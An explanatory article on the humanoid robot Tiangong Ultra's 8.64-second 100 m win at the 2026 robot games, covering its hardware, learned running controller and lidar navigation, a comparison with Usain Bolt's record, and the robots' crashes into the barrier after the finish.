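The robot weighs 75 kg, at least a third more than in 2025, although Tang said a lightweight design had reduced the weight of the whole machine. He may have been comparing it with an earlier 2026 prototype, or a lighter trunk may have offset only part of the weight added by bigger motors and a bigger battery. The 2025 figure may also have left out the battery.

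On the day the Games opened, TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games set to kick off in China* (2026) described an unnamed contender that was 1.8 m tall, weighed 80 kg and had passed 11 m/s in laboratory tests in April. This may have been Tiangong Ultra, since the description does not fit two other fast robots. MirrorMe's Bolt was shorter and lighter in China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026), and Unitree's H1 weighed 62 kg in China Daily's *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* (2026).

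Tiangong Ultra is a plausible match. Its height is right, and TVB News described a robot trained on the movements of Olympic champions, which fits Guo's statement that his team used recordings of fast human runners. But other makers also train their robots on human movement, so this is only a reasonable guess. If it was the same model, it lost about 5 kg between April and August, which would agree with Tang.

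The robot's height is also uncertain. 沈 wrote that it was taller than its 2025 predecessor, which Han put at 1.8 m. If both are right, the 2026 robot is taller than 1.8 m, but no report gives another figure.

### Joints, hands and the question of a special build

沈 also reported that Tiangong Ultra has "up to 42" degrees of freedom. That number is suspicious for a sprinter because it matches the figure in X-Humanoid's brochure for Tiangong 2.0, a general-purpose robot with hands, and working fingers can account for a large share of a robot's degrees of freedom.

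Scott Walter, research director at the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy, described nearly the opposite design in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). He said the builders of the record-setting robots had removed many degrees of freedom from the arms, hips and ankles, leaving no wrists or hands. This made the robots lighter and let the designers move mass higher up the limbs.

Walter's account makes mechanical sense and agrees with what X-Humanoid's engineers said about weight. Unitree also took the head and hands off its H1 for the 10 m/s run in April. But Walter was an outside observer and gave no joint count. "Up to 42" could also be true of the most fully equipped version of the model, even if the racing version had far fewer.

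Tiangong Ultras won the 400 m and 1,500 m, which both have bends, so part of his description is too broad. He said the robots could only accelerate in a straight line and could not run the curve to slow down, which may describe the end of the 100 m. If the 100 m machines had lost hip joints needed for turning, they were built differently from the ones in the longer races.

Walter also said that the winners could not have run the 4 × 100 m relay because they had no hands to pass the baton. Yet a photo in the same Live Science article is captioned as showing robots from "Team Tiangong Ultra" in the relay final on 25 August. It is unclear from the caption whether the 100 m winner was among them, or how one runner handed over to the next. Walter may be right that the individual sprinters could not have run the relay, even if other robots of the same model did.

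The five-task contest raises the same problem. 张 reports that the Tianjiao team, which won the 100 m, also won this contest with a Tiangong Ultra, in 7 minutes 38 seconds. The tasks included carrying a heavy load, passing an object and grasping a target, which would be hard without hands or grippers. But the Beijing News had reported on 24 August that X-Humanoid would enter Tiangong 3.0 in that event. Either the team changed its plans or one of the reports has the wrong model.

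A stripped-down racing version of Tiangong Ultra would explain most of this. X-Humanoid could fit hands for the five-task contest and remove them for the sprint, much as Unitree modified its H1. Guo told Baptista that Ultra began as an experiment in how far humanoid movement could go and was not originally designed to win a race. It has since become a specialised machine. X-Humanoid launched Tiangong 3.0 in February for general work, with touch-based control of the whole body, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026).

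It is still unclear how much the sprint version differed from the standard Ultra. According to Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* (2026), the first reports after the opening heat gave no exact configuration, dimensions or power specifications. Guo's interview later supplied a weight and a top speed, but no joint count. Guo also said that differences in behaviour between robots of the same model caused trouble during the Games, when crashes forced teams to use their backups.

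## How the robot learned to run and stay in its lane

In the 100 m, Tiangong Ultra's software had to keep the robot running without a fall and inside its lane. X-Humanoid's engineers have described both tasks in interviews, but only in outline. Neither the company nor Peking University is known to have published a paper on the sprint software. Research on other robots shows how such systems usually work.

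### From sensor readings to joint torques

A running robot repeats a short cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the state of the body, a trained program called a policy calculates where each joint should go next, and controllers in the joints drive the motors towards those positions.

Guo told Cover News that Tiangong Ultra senses its own state as it runs. 快科技 lists an inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, along with six-axis force sensors and 3D vision. That list may describe the 2025 robot, since the article gives that robot's weight. A robot of this kind also needs an encoder in each joint to measure its angle and speed.

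The closest published example from X-Humanoid is a walking controller for a full-size humanoid that carries boxes. Fu, Zhong and colleagues developed it with two of the company's researchers, including Tang, and describe it in *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026). The policy receives a command for speed, turning rate and body height, along with the direction of gravity, the body's rotation rate, the angles and speeds of 27 joints, and its own last output. These inputs don't include the robot's actual speed over the ground, so a second network estimates it from recent readings.

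*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University, describes a controller that is closer to a sprinter's, built for a robot 1.8 m tall. The controller's policy takes the last ten sets of readings, covering 0.2 seconds, and outputs a target angle for each of 17 joints. Its network is tiny by current standards, with about 470,000 adjustable numbers.

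Target angles still have to become torques. In the usual method, each joint behaves like a spring with a damper:

τ = k × (θ_target − θ) − d × ω

Here τ is the torque, k the stiffness of the spring, θ the joint's angle, d the damping and ω the joint's speed. With a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, a motionless joint half a radian from its target gets 50 N·m of torque. Tang told the Beijing News in *具身进化论* (2026) that engineers have to fine-tune stiffness and damping for every type of robot body. He was speaking about humanoids in general, but his remark suggests that Tiangong Ultra's joints work this way too.

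Huang and colleagues ran their policy 50 times a second. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), whose team from the Japanese company GMO raced a Unitree G1 at the 2026 Games, report the same rate in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*. The GMO team's software filled in the movement between targets, so the joints received 1,000 updates a second.

X-Humanoid has not published how often its own robot receives new targets. If a robot received 50 sets of targets a second and took six steps a second, it would get about eight sets per step. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed in the final, it would travel 23 cm between sets.

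### Training on human runners

Imitation learning trains a program to reproduce recorded movements. Tang said most developers now combine it with reinforcement learning. They record people running, jumping, dancing or boxing, then use the recordings as a starting point for trial and error. Guo said his team had collected data from faster human runners this year, but did not say who they were or how fast they ran.

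The recordings of human movement can be short. Inami and colleagues used seven 50 m sprints by two people in motion-capture suits, and scaled the movement down to 85–91% to suit the robot's shorter legs. Huang and colleagues used 268 seconds of recordings, covering standing, turning on the spot, walking and running.

Both groups then trained a second network to distinguish the human recordings from the simulated robot's movements. The policy earned points when its movements resembled the recordings. Huang and colleagues gave these points a weight of 20% and assigned the other 80% to following commands and protecting the robot.

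Human examples make a robot look natural, and they can also reduce the strain on its joints. The simulated robot that Inami and colleagues trained without recordings of people pushed its hip joints to their torque limit, and did so less when they added the recordings.

Recordings of human runners are of limited help because no human has run at 17 m/s, the top speed Guo gives for Tiangong Ultra. Huang and colleagues found that at higher speeds their robot ran less like the human examples, with its body lower and its arm swing exaggerated. Trial and error probably shaped the fastest part of Tiangong Ultra's run, unless X-Humanoid sped up its recordings.

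Most of this trial and error happens in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once. Huang and colleagues simulated about 33,000 robots on eight graphics cards, and a full training run took about 15 hours. A team with similar equipment could train a new policy between the semifinal and the final, though it is not known whether X-Humanoid did so.

### An example reward

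Engineers used to write equations for each of a robot's movements, Han told Cover News, but many movements were too hard to describe that way. With reinforcement learning, they write a reward instead. X-Humanoid has not published the one it used for sprinting. The formula below is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

Reward per second = v − 0.2 × P − J − 100 × F

Each second, the robot earns points equal to its forward speed v in metres per second. It loses 0.2 points for each kilowatt of power P and one point for each of its J overloaded joints. F is 1 if the robot falls during that second and 0 otherwise.

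Suppose one gait reaches 10 m/s, uses 8 kW and overloads two joints. It scores 10 − 1.6 − 2 = 6.4 points a second. Another gait reaches 9.5 m/s, uses 6 kW and overloads no joints, so it scores 9.5 − 1.2 = 8.3. Training would favour the slower gait. Without the overload penalty, the faster one would win by 8.4 to 8.3. A fall loses about as many points as the slower gait scores in 12 seconds. This formula would not teach the robot to brake after the finish.

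Reward functions used in practice have more terms. Fu and colleagues used 24, including penalties for slipping feet, hard landings and jerky movements. Their robot earned points for matching a commanded speed rather than for going as fast as possible. This lets engineers start with a low target speed and raise it during training, as Inami and colleagues did.

Huang and colleagues had to stop the reward for human-like movement from going below zero. Otherwise, the policy learned to end its attempts early, because a short attempt lost fewer points.

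### Tiangong Omni's gait

Training can make a robot run very differently from its human examples. X-Humanoid's smaller runner, Tiangong Omni, which is 1.35 m tall and weighs 39 kg, won the small-size 400 m with raised hands and a twisting waist, a style Chinese viewers called the "shy" run.

According to Han, the team began with a human sprinter's normal arm swing, and this gait emerged over repeated training in simulation (华, 孙 and 孙, 2026, *“捂脸跑”天工Omni机器人夺冠！娇羞跑姿背后暗藏硬核科技算法*). The engineers did not design it, and Han denied that they had copied it from a slender human runner.

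A runner's swinging legs twist the trunk back and forth. Human runners counter much of this with their arms, while Omni used its waist and hips. This spared its shoulders, which can overheat when the arms swing fast. In Economic Daily's *害羞但夺冠！机器人：姿势不重要，向前最重要* (2026), Han said the heat and extra energy use could have kept Omni from finishing the 400 m.

It is less clear what in the training produced the gait. Tang said it was the fastest one the algorithm found, and Cover News reported that the team's initial goal was simply to run fast. But rewarding speed alone would not reduce the load on the shoulders unless that load also slowed the simulated robot.

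A column in DoNews, *“娇羞式”跑姿爆火背后，机器人进化出了最优解* (2026), attributes the gait to a system that added points for speed and deducted them for overheated joints. This would explain the gait well, but the column gives no source for this detail. Inami and colleagues left temperature out of their reward because motor heating is hard to simulate, and instead penalised the square of the torque as a stand-in for heat. A similar penalty on Omni's shoulders could have led to the same gait.

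The gait worked well enough for Omni to win, but how much time it saved is unknown because X-Humanoid has not published a comparison of Omni running with and without a normal arm swing.

### From simulation to the track

The sim-to-real gap that slowed Cassie has many small causes. A real motor responds slightly late, a leg bends under load, and a rubber sole may grip less than expected. Han called the gap a problem the whole field was still working on.

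The most common remedy is to vary the simulation. Inami and colleagues varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 20%, the strength of its motors by up to 10%, and the friction of the ground. They also made the simulated motors weaken as they heated up. A policy that can run under all these conditions is more likely to work on the real robot.

In simulation, developers also add errors to the sensor readings and delays to the motors. Huang and colleagues tested their finished policy in a second simulator, which can expose behaviours that work only in the first. Their policy then ran on a real robot without further training, as did Fu and colleagues' box-carrying policy. X-Humanoid has not said which of these methods it used for Tiangong Ultra.

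The gap matters more at top speed, when the joints have little torque left for corrections. In simulation, Huang and colleagues' robot recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. The lack of spare torque may also help explain the differences Guo noticed between robots of the same model, since a slightly weak motor matters most when the robot needs all its torque.

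New hardware widens the gap between the simulation and the real robot again until engineers update the simulation and retrain the policy. Omni went through this shortly before the Games. Han told the Beijing News that it had been slower a month earlier and the team had since made it lighter, more powerful and better cooled. According to the DoNews column, its earlier top speed was 6 to 7 m/s and the new hardware arrived only two weeks before the event. Omni averaged 8.8 m/s in the 400 m final, including its time penalty.

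### Published results on fast running

The fastest humanoid runs in research papers from 2026 are well behind Tiangong Ultra's 11.6 m/s average.

| Research | Robot | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.8 m, 60 kg | 7.1 m/s average over 100 m |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.36 m, 40 kg | 4.5 m/s average over 100 m |
| Inami and colleagues | Unitree G1, 36.5 kg | 4.1 m/s average over 100 m |
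| Wei and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 6 m/s peak |
| Olkin and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 3.3 m/s peak |

The most useful comparison is Huang and colleagues' larger robot, which ran 100 m in 14 seconds on an athletics track. The team measured the distance with a tape and timed the run from video. The robot averaged 7.14 m/s, slightly more than the commanded 7.0 m/s. Either it ran faster than commanded, or it was already moving when the timing began.

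Its training combined human recordings with reinforcement learning, much as Guo and Tang described for Tiangong Ultra. But its leg joints had a peak torque of 330 N·m, close to that of X-Humanoid's 2025 robot. At top speed the hips and knees used about 99% of their available torque, and the simulated robot ran faster when the researchers raised the torque limit. This supports Han's view that hardware sets the upper limit. Similar training on a robot with much weaker joints produced a time more than five seconds slower.

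Heat was the main limit for the G1 that Inami and colleagues entered in the small-size division, for robots up to 1.4 m tall. In early tests its motors shut down after about 50 m and it fell. The team added metal plates to carry heat away and trained the policy to use less torque at the hips. The robot then finished the 100 m in 24.3 seconds, although its electronics reached 120°C after 22 seconds and the software began to slow it down.

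Two other groups worked on getting more from limited human recordings. In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a peak speed of 6 m/s with a G1. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) produced a set of running movements from a single human demonstration. Their G1 reached only 3.3 m/s, but it avoided obstacles while running outdoors.

### Staying in the lane

Even a straight race requires steering. A robot that starts in the middle of a 1.22 m lane, pointing one degree off course, crosses the lane line after 35 m. That takes three seconds at Tiangong Ultra's average speed in the final.

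In 2025, Tiangong Ultra followed the painted lines. Inami and colleagues used the same general method in 2026 and described its difficulties. Running tilted the head camera from side to side by two to three degrees, other robots hid parts of the lines, and the ceiling lights made the track unevenly bright. The camera took 15 pictures a second, so a robot moving at 11.6 m/s would cover 77 cm between pictures.

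Their software first rotated each picture to level it. It then found the lane lines, placed them on a map of the ground and combined them with lines from earlier pictures to fill in any that were hidden. Finally, it aimed for a point six metres ahead in the middle of the lane and sent a speed and a turning rate to the running policy.

X-Humanoid changed its method for 2026. Han told the Beijing News that Tiangong Ultra and Omni now located themselves on a map and no longer had to see the lines. The DoNews column describes a 3D map made in advance and a sensor it calls *leida*, the Chinese word for radar, which is also used for lidar. The sensor was probably lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

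In a typical system of this kind, engineers first scan the venue to make a map and mark the lane on it. During the race, the software compares new scans with the map to find the robot's position and direction, then corrects any drift from the middle of the lane. Walls and stands are easier to detect than a thin painted line, and they stay visible when another robot blocks the view of the track. However, the team needs access to the venue beforehand, and a lane marked in the wrong place on the map will send the robot the wrong way.

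Tiangong Ultra needed good navigation, but using a map does not seem to have given it a large advantage on the straight. Han said the new navigation had naturally led to much faster times, but Honor's results cast some doubt on this for the 100 m. Gao Shiming, who leads work on robot perception at Honor, told 沈 that Lightning used only cameras in the 100 m, including extra ones at the hip to keep it on its line. Lightning was only 0.08 seconds slower than Tiangong Ultra in both the opening heat and the semifinal round.

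It may have helped more in the longer races. Tang said X-Humanoid's robots could lean into a bend like a motorcycle and hold more than 10 m/s. The track at the Games had tighter bends than a normal athletics track, with a radius of about 26.5 m in the lane that Inami and colleagues measured. At 10 m/s, a robot has to lean about 21 degrees to stay balanced on a bend of that radius.

### What "fully autonomous" covered

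In the 100 m, "fully autonomous" meant that nobody steered the robot after the start. A person still had to set it off, as in 2025. Inami et al. and the DoNews column both describe operators sending the command after the official start, so Tiangong Ultra's 8.64 seconds very probably includes a human reaction time. The pause at the start of the 9.39-second heat very probably does too, although nobody has published how much of it came from the operator.

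People also did much of the work before the race. Guo told the Beijing News that his team had adapted the control and navigation software for high speed. If the navigation worked as Han and the DoNews column described, someone had also mapped the hall. The robot had a flat, straight lane with a known end, so it did not have to choose a route, recognise objects or decide what to do next.

Even this limited autonomy could fail. In the 400 m semifinal, the G1 that Inami and colleagues entered ran diagonally across its lane and fell after about five seconds. Its lane detection had looked wrong when they switched the system on, but they had no time to fix it. They suspected that a fall that morning had bent the camera mount, but they couldn't check because a technical problem had left them without a recording. A remote operator might have steered the robot back. In the 1,500 m, only seven of the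 35 entrants finished.

The five-task contest required broader autonomy than the sprint because, as Xinhua described, the robots had to stop and do jobs along a 100 m track. Zhang said the winning Tiangong Ultra did this without remote control. Its run took about 53 times as long as the sprint.

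## How 8.64 seconds compares with Usain Bolt's 9.58

Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.57 m/s in the final, about 11% faster than Bolt's average of 10.44 m/s in his record run. Its time was 0.94 seconds shorter. Bolt was close to his top speed by halfway, while the robot started slowly and made up the time later.

### Bolt's run in Berlin

Bolt set his record at the World Championships in Berlin on 16 August 2009. The German Athletics Federation's *Biomechanical analyses of selected events at the 12th IAAF World Championships* lists his reaction time as 0.146 seconds, the tailwind as 0.9 m/s and his step count as 40.92.

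High-speed cameras timed every 20 m of the race, and a laser behind the runners timed every 10 m. The laser times below could be off by up to 0.02 seconds, according to Lindstrom (2009) in Track & Field News. Each speed is 10 m divided by the time Bolt took to cover it.

| Distance | Bolt's time | Speed over the last 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.89 s | 5.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 2.88 s | 10.1 m/s |
| 30 m | 3.78 s | 11.1 m/s |
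| 40 m | 4.64 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 50 m | 5.47 s | 12.0 m/s |
| 60 m | 6.29 s | 12.2 m/s |
| 70 m | 7.10 s | 12.3 m/s |
| 80 m | 7.92 s | 12.2 m/s |
| 90 m | 8.75 s | 12.0 m/s |
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 12.0 m/s |

Bolt passed 80 m at 7.92 seconds and 90 m at 8.75 seconds, so at 8.64 seconds he was at about 88.7 m. If he and the robot had raced side by side with these times, he would have been about 11.3 m behind when the robot finished. The laser's error changes that gap by about a quarter of a metre.

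Published figures for Bolt's top speed differ slightly. Lindstrom gives a laser reading of 12.27 m/s at about 65 m. Carveth (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19*, gives 12.42 m/s, his average speed between 60 m and 80 m based on camera times, which show him covering those 20 m in 1.61 seconds. The laser gives 1.63 seconds for the same stretch, or 12.27 m/s, so the difference is within the measurement error. Tiangong Ultra's average speed, including the standing start, was about 94% of Bolt's peak.

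### Estimating the robot's top speed

The organisers have not published split times for the robots' final, and no detailed video analysis of it is known. A simple model still narrows down the top speed. Suppose the robot accelerates at a constant rate a until it reaches a speed v, then holds that speed to the line. Its time in seconds is:

time = 100/v + v/(2a)

The first part is the time the race would take if the robot ran at full speed from the start. The second is the time it loses while speeding up. The robot takes v/a seconds to reach full speed and averages half of v over that time, so it loses half of v/a.

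Several combinations of speed and acceleration give 8.64 seconds:

| Top speed | Acceleration needed | Distance needed to reach top speed | Time at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s | 9.8 m/s² | 8 m | 1.44 s |
| 13 m/s | 6.9 m/s² | 12 m | 1.71 s |
| 14.5 m/s | 4.2 m/s² | 25 m | 2.19 s |
| 17 m/s | 3.1 m/s² | 47 m | 2.55 s |

Limited shoe grip makes the 12.5 m/s case very hard. A runner accelerates by pushing backwards on the track, and the sole slips if the ratio of that push to the force pressing the sole down exceeds the coefficient of friction. Over a whole stride, the downward force equals the runner's weight on average, so the greatest possible acceleration is the coefficient multiplied by 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity.

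To accelerate at 9.8 m/s², the robot would therefore need a coefficient of friction of 1.0 for the first 1.3 seconds, on rubber soles without spikes. It would also have to lean forward at about 45 degrees to stay balanced. Bolt did not accelerate that fast even with starting blocks. *On the performance of Usain Bolt in the 100 metre sprint* (Hernández Gómez, Marquina and Gómez, 2013) fitted a mathematical model to his run and found an initial acceleration of 9.5 m/s². In the model, this falls by about half in the first 0.9 seconds.

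A friction coefficient of 0.7 is a more cautious assumption for a robot that has to keep its footing. It allows an acceleration of 6.9 m/s² and gives a top speed of 13 m/s, which is a reasonable rough minimum. The real top speed is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the delay before the robot moves and uses a constant acceleration up to top speed.

Even 13 m/s fits poorly with how the robot started, because it would mean the robot reached 10 m almost 0.2 seconds before Bolt. However, Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist who works with USA Track and Field, estimated in AsiaOne that Bolt would have been almost two seconds ahead at 5 m, apparently referring to the robot's 9.39-second heat.

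Hunter's figure is probably too large. Bolt reaches 5 m after about 1.3 seconds in Hernández Gómez and colleagues' model, so the robot would have got there after about 3.2 seconds. To finish in 9.39 seconds, it would have had to average over 15 m/s for the remaining 95 m, while still accelerating for part of the way. But even if Bolt would have been only half a second ahead of the final's winner at 5 m, the winner would still have needed to reach about 14.5 to 17 m/s, depending on how much of that half-second it spent standing still.

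Another check comes from Honor's Lightning, which reportedly peaked at 14.5 m/s in a 9.32-second practice run. In this model, that implies an acceleration of about 3.0 m/s². At the same acceleration, Tiangong Ultra would have needed a top speed of about 17.5 m/s to finish in 8.64 seconds, or about 17 m/s if both runs began with a delay of a third of a second. Guo has said that his robot accelerates more slowly than Lightning, which would raise the required top speed.

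This agrees well with Guo's statement that the robot can exceed 17 m/s, reported in *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China’s robot champion races towards real-world work* (Baptista, 2026). In the model, a robot with that top speed draws level with Bolt at about 60 m and gains all 0.94 seconds over the last 40 m. Guo also described late acceleration in the final, and said he relaxed only once the robot had passed 50 m.

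These speeds call for caution because Guo did not say whether the robot reached 17 m/s in the final, in another race or in testing, and Honor has not explained how it measured Lightning's peak. Lightning also improved to 8.94 seconds in the semifinal, so its practice run may understate how fast it could accelerate by then.

At about six steps a second, its rate in the heat, the robot would cover 2.8 m with each step when running at 17 m/s. Bolt's steps averaged 2.85 m over his last 20 m, but he is 1.96 m tall and the robot is about 1.8 m. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, described the robot's steps as smaller and choppier than a human sprinter's. Either the robot's steps became much longer late in the race or it took them faster.

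A peak speed of 15 to 17 m/s in the final fits the evidence best. Anyone with steady side-on video of the last 20 m could settle the matter by timing the robot between two marks on the track.

### How the race conditions differed

| Condition | Bolt, 2009 | Tiangong Ultra, 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Crouched in blocks | Standing, without blocks | Bolt |
| Reaction | 0.146 s | Probably 0.3 s or more | Bolt |
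| Timing | Championship electronic timing | Method unpublished | Unknown |
| Wind | 0.9 m/s tailwind | Indoors | Bolt |
| Footwear | Spikes | Rubber soles | Bolt |
| Energy source | Muscles | Battery and motors | Robot |
| Body | Human | Built and modified for running | Robot |
| Number of runners | One man in every round | Several robots of one model | Robot |
| After the finish | Fit to race again | Crashed into a barrier | Robot |

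The robot's largest estimated loss of time was at the start. In the heat, it stood still for almost a second after the signal. Guo estimated that his team had cut the robot's reaction time by about half a second by the semifinal. Its 100-metre time fell by 0.53 seconds between the two races, so nearly all of the improvement may have come from starting sooner rather than running faster.

That would leave a delay of just under half a second in the semifinal. Guo said the robot reacted even faster in the final, but gave no figure. If the delay in the final was 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the robot ran the 100 metres in about 8.3 seconds once it started moving. Bolt took 9.43 seconds after his reaction time, so the gap would widen to about 1.1 or 1.2 seconds. These figures are rough, and different machines may have run the three rounds.

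Starting blocks would have helped too, because they give a sprinter something solid to push against, so grip matters less in the first stride. Hunter thought robots could become "a lot faster" with them. The robot would first have to learn to start from a crouch and rise into a run without falling. According to Open Magazine, Guo expects Tiangong Ultra to approach eight seconds before its hardware limits it. A reaction as quick as Bolt's would provide roughly 25% to 40% of that improvement.

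Wind also helped Bolt slightly. Lindstrom cites an estimate that his run was worth 9.63 seconds in still air, and Hernández Gómez and colleagues calculated 9.68. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Hernández Gómez and colleagues assumed that Bolt had a frontal area of 0.8 m², which is large for a runner, and called their own wind calculation crude. The robots ran inside a skating hall, presumably in almost still air. Tiangong Ultra's lead over a windless 9.63 would be 0.99 seconds.

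Timing is the main unknown. 沈 reported that a gun started the final, as in human athletics, and under the 2025 rules, the clock stopped when the robot's trunk reached the line. But Humanoid.guide noted after the heat that the reports did not explain the timing method or start protocol. Those details mattered more in the heat, when the robot beat Bolt's time by only 0.19 seconds. In the final it beat his time by 0.94 seconds, and even a person with a stopwatch would be unlikely to make an error that large.

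Bolt had the advantage in grip because his spikes dug into the track. It is less clear whether other features of the robots' feet helped them. World Athletics, which governs the sport, now limits soles to 20 mm thick because a thick, springy sole can return energy to the runner. The published rules for the robots do not mention a comparable limit, and X-Humanoid has said that Tiangong Ultra's hardware changed but has not described its soles.

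### Motors, muscles and spare robots

Motors gave the robot its largest advantage, but freedom from fatigue explains only a small part of it. Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, told AsiaOne that even world-class sprinters tire and slow in the last 20 m, while Tiangong Ultra did not appear to slow. Bolt slowed only slightly, from 0.81 seconds for his fastest 10 m to 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83 for his last three. Holding his best pace to the line would have saved him only about 0.05 seconds.

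The bigger difference is how hard each runner can push at high speed. A muscle produces less force the faster it shortens. In Hernández Gómez and colleagues' model, the power Bolt used to gain speed peaked at 2.6 kW, or about 30 watts per kilogram of body weight, after 0.89 seconds, when he was running at only 6.2 m/s.

In the 17 m/s case above, a 75 kg robot needs 3.9 kW, or about 52 watts per kilogram, just before it reaches top speed. Motors also lose torque as they spin faster, but Tiangong Ultra's were powerful enough to keep it accelerating well past Bolt's top speed.

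Muscles have the advantage of working with tendons, which absorb energy when the foot lands and return some of it as the runner pushes off. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid robot laboratory at the South Korean university KAIST, said a motor is simpler because it creates rotation directly and can be attached at the joint. Engineers can also choose the motor, gearing and leg length to suit the race.

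Honor lengthened the legs of its robot Lightning from 95 cm to 1.05 m between the April half-marathon and the August Games, a change no sprinter can make. X-Humanoid has not said whether it changed the length of Tiangong Ultra's legs, but it redesigned the robot's joints and trunk for speed, and the racing version may have had no hands.

Bolt had to run every round himself, and he eased off in the second to save energy. His times were 10.20, 10.03, 9.89 and 9.58 seconds. Tiangong Ultra's best times came from robots belonging to at least two teams. X-Humanoid brought three running strategies to the Games, and Baptista reported that the robot used a different program in each round. On the morning of the final, engineers were still testing a new program, which worked in trials but not on the competition track.

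The robots also had less need to finish undamaged. Staff sprayed some of the finalists with fire extinguishers as the robots lay on the ground, and almost all of the runners left on stretchers, according to AP. Scott Walter, the robotics analyst quoted by Live Science, said the winners were in no condition to stand on the podium. Bolt, by contrast, set a world record in the 200 m four days after his 9.58.

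A crash after the line does not improve the recorded time, but if a robot does not have to finish in one piece, its engineers can choose a faster gait and a lighter body that would be unsuitable for repeated use. Bolt could not sacrifice durability for speed in this way.

### Whether the robot beat Bolt

The argument that Tiangong Ultra beat Bolt is that both covered 100 m on two legs in a scheduled competition, and the robot took 0.94 seconds less. The differences in starting position, reaction, wind and grip all worked against the robot. Jung Moon-hyun, a sports scientist at Chungnam National University in South Korea, called the run a remarkable advance because humanoids can now keep their balance at speeds that people cannot match.

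Machines have outrun people for well over a century, and nobody counts a motorcycle's time as a 100 m record. The robot's run is more interesting than a motorcycle's because a machine with legs has to catch its own weight at every step. That makes its speed a real achievement in robotics, but the power still comes from a battery.

Carveth's objection is about rules. Athletics sets limits before a race and checks afterwards that the athlete kept to them. World Athletics rejected Jacob Kiplimo's half-marathon time of 56:42 in 2025 because the pace vehicle had sheltered him from the wind. By contrast, the World Humanoid Robot Sports Federation, which sanctions the Games, grew out of the Games in 2025. Carveth was writing about the 9.39-second heat, but the objection also applies to the final.

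Independent officials would make the robot's time more trustworthy, but it still would not be a human record. Athletics restricts shoes and wind because small amounts of outside help can decide a race between people. Those rules were not meant to compare people with a runner powered entirely by motors. After the semifinal, humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* similarly treated the time as a valid competition result that did not establish equivalence with human athletes.

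No one can correct the two times for all the differences. The effect of a tailwind or a slow reaction can be estimated, and correcting for these makes the robot's lead larger. But the advantages the robot gets from its motors and purpose-built body cannot be converted into seconds, because it could not run without them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "record". Live Science wrote that robots "broke four human athletics records", but also that their performances did not officially replace those records. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* likewise said that robots broke Bolt's record in the heat, but noted that engineers had built the machines for a specific purpose. Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m faster than any person has, but it did not break Bolt's record, which is still 9.58 seconds.

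## Why the robot hit the padded wall after the finish

The winning Tiangong Ultra probably crossed the line at 15 to 17 m/s, with only a short stretch of track between it and a padded wall. From that speed, a runner on rubber soles needs roughly 16 to 21 m to stop even with near-perfect braking, and the stretch may well have been shorter than that. The rules also didn't reward stopping, so teams had little reason to slow their robots sooner.

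### The crashes, round by round

In the opening heat on 22 August, the Tianzhuo team's Tiangong Ultra finished in 9.39 seconds, immediately lost its balance and crashed hard into the wall, Global Times reported. *An Ode to the Stability Algorithm* (2026), an article from the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, says the robot stumbled towards spectators, who had to step aside. Honor's Lightning collapsed after its own impact and left on a stretcher.

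BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) reports that the robots hit the wall at full speed. This is compatible with a loss of balance, because a robot moving at 15 m/s covers 12 m in 0.8 seconds and can trip after the line but still reach the wall with most of its speed.

Scientific American reported that most of the robots that ran the 100 m that day hit the wall and one caught fire. A photo caption in a news round-up by Dreier (2026) describes a robot, probably the same one, that fell and burned after crossing the line in the heats. Neither account names the robot, and nothing connects it with the 9.39-second run.

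Baptista and colleagues reported a small torso fire during the semifinal in the robot that ran 8.86 seconds. No report links any other fire to any of the three record runs.

Several robots, including the champion, hit the barrier in the final. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the machines lying on the ground, according to AP. An AP photo shows officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier, but the caption does not identify the robot.

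| Round | Tiangong Ultra | Other or unnamed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Heats, 22 August | The 9.39 s robot lost its balance and hit the wall | Lightning collapsed and left on a stretcher; most sprinters hit the wall; one robot caught fire |
| Semifinal, 25 August | The 8.86 s robot hit the mat, collapsed and had a small fire | — |
| Final, 26 August | The winner hit the barrier | Several robots hit the barrier; some threw sparks; at least one burned; almost all left on stretchers |

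The winner may have been among the robots that sparked or burned, but no report says so. It probably left on a stretcher, since almost all five finalists did.

Nobody has published a list of the damage or explained the fires. A hard impact can crush a lithium battery or cut through a power cable, and either can cause a short circuit. The fire in the semifinal robot's torso would be consistent with a battery mounted there, though X-Humanoid has not said where the battery is.

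### The accident before the Games

A widely shared video shows another crash, during warm-ups at the venue. A robot running at high speed reached the bend, failed to brake and hit an electrical box that staff had wrapped in padding. It fell, and sparks flew from its waist, 快科技 reported on 20 August, two days before the Games opened.

That report does not name the robot. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identified it as a Unitree H1 that had veered off course. That article is the only source for the identification, but there is no evidence that the robot was a Tiangong Ultra.

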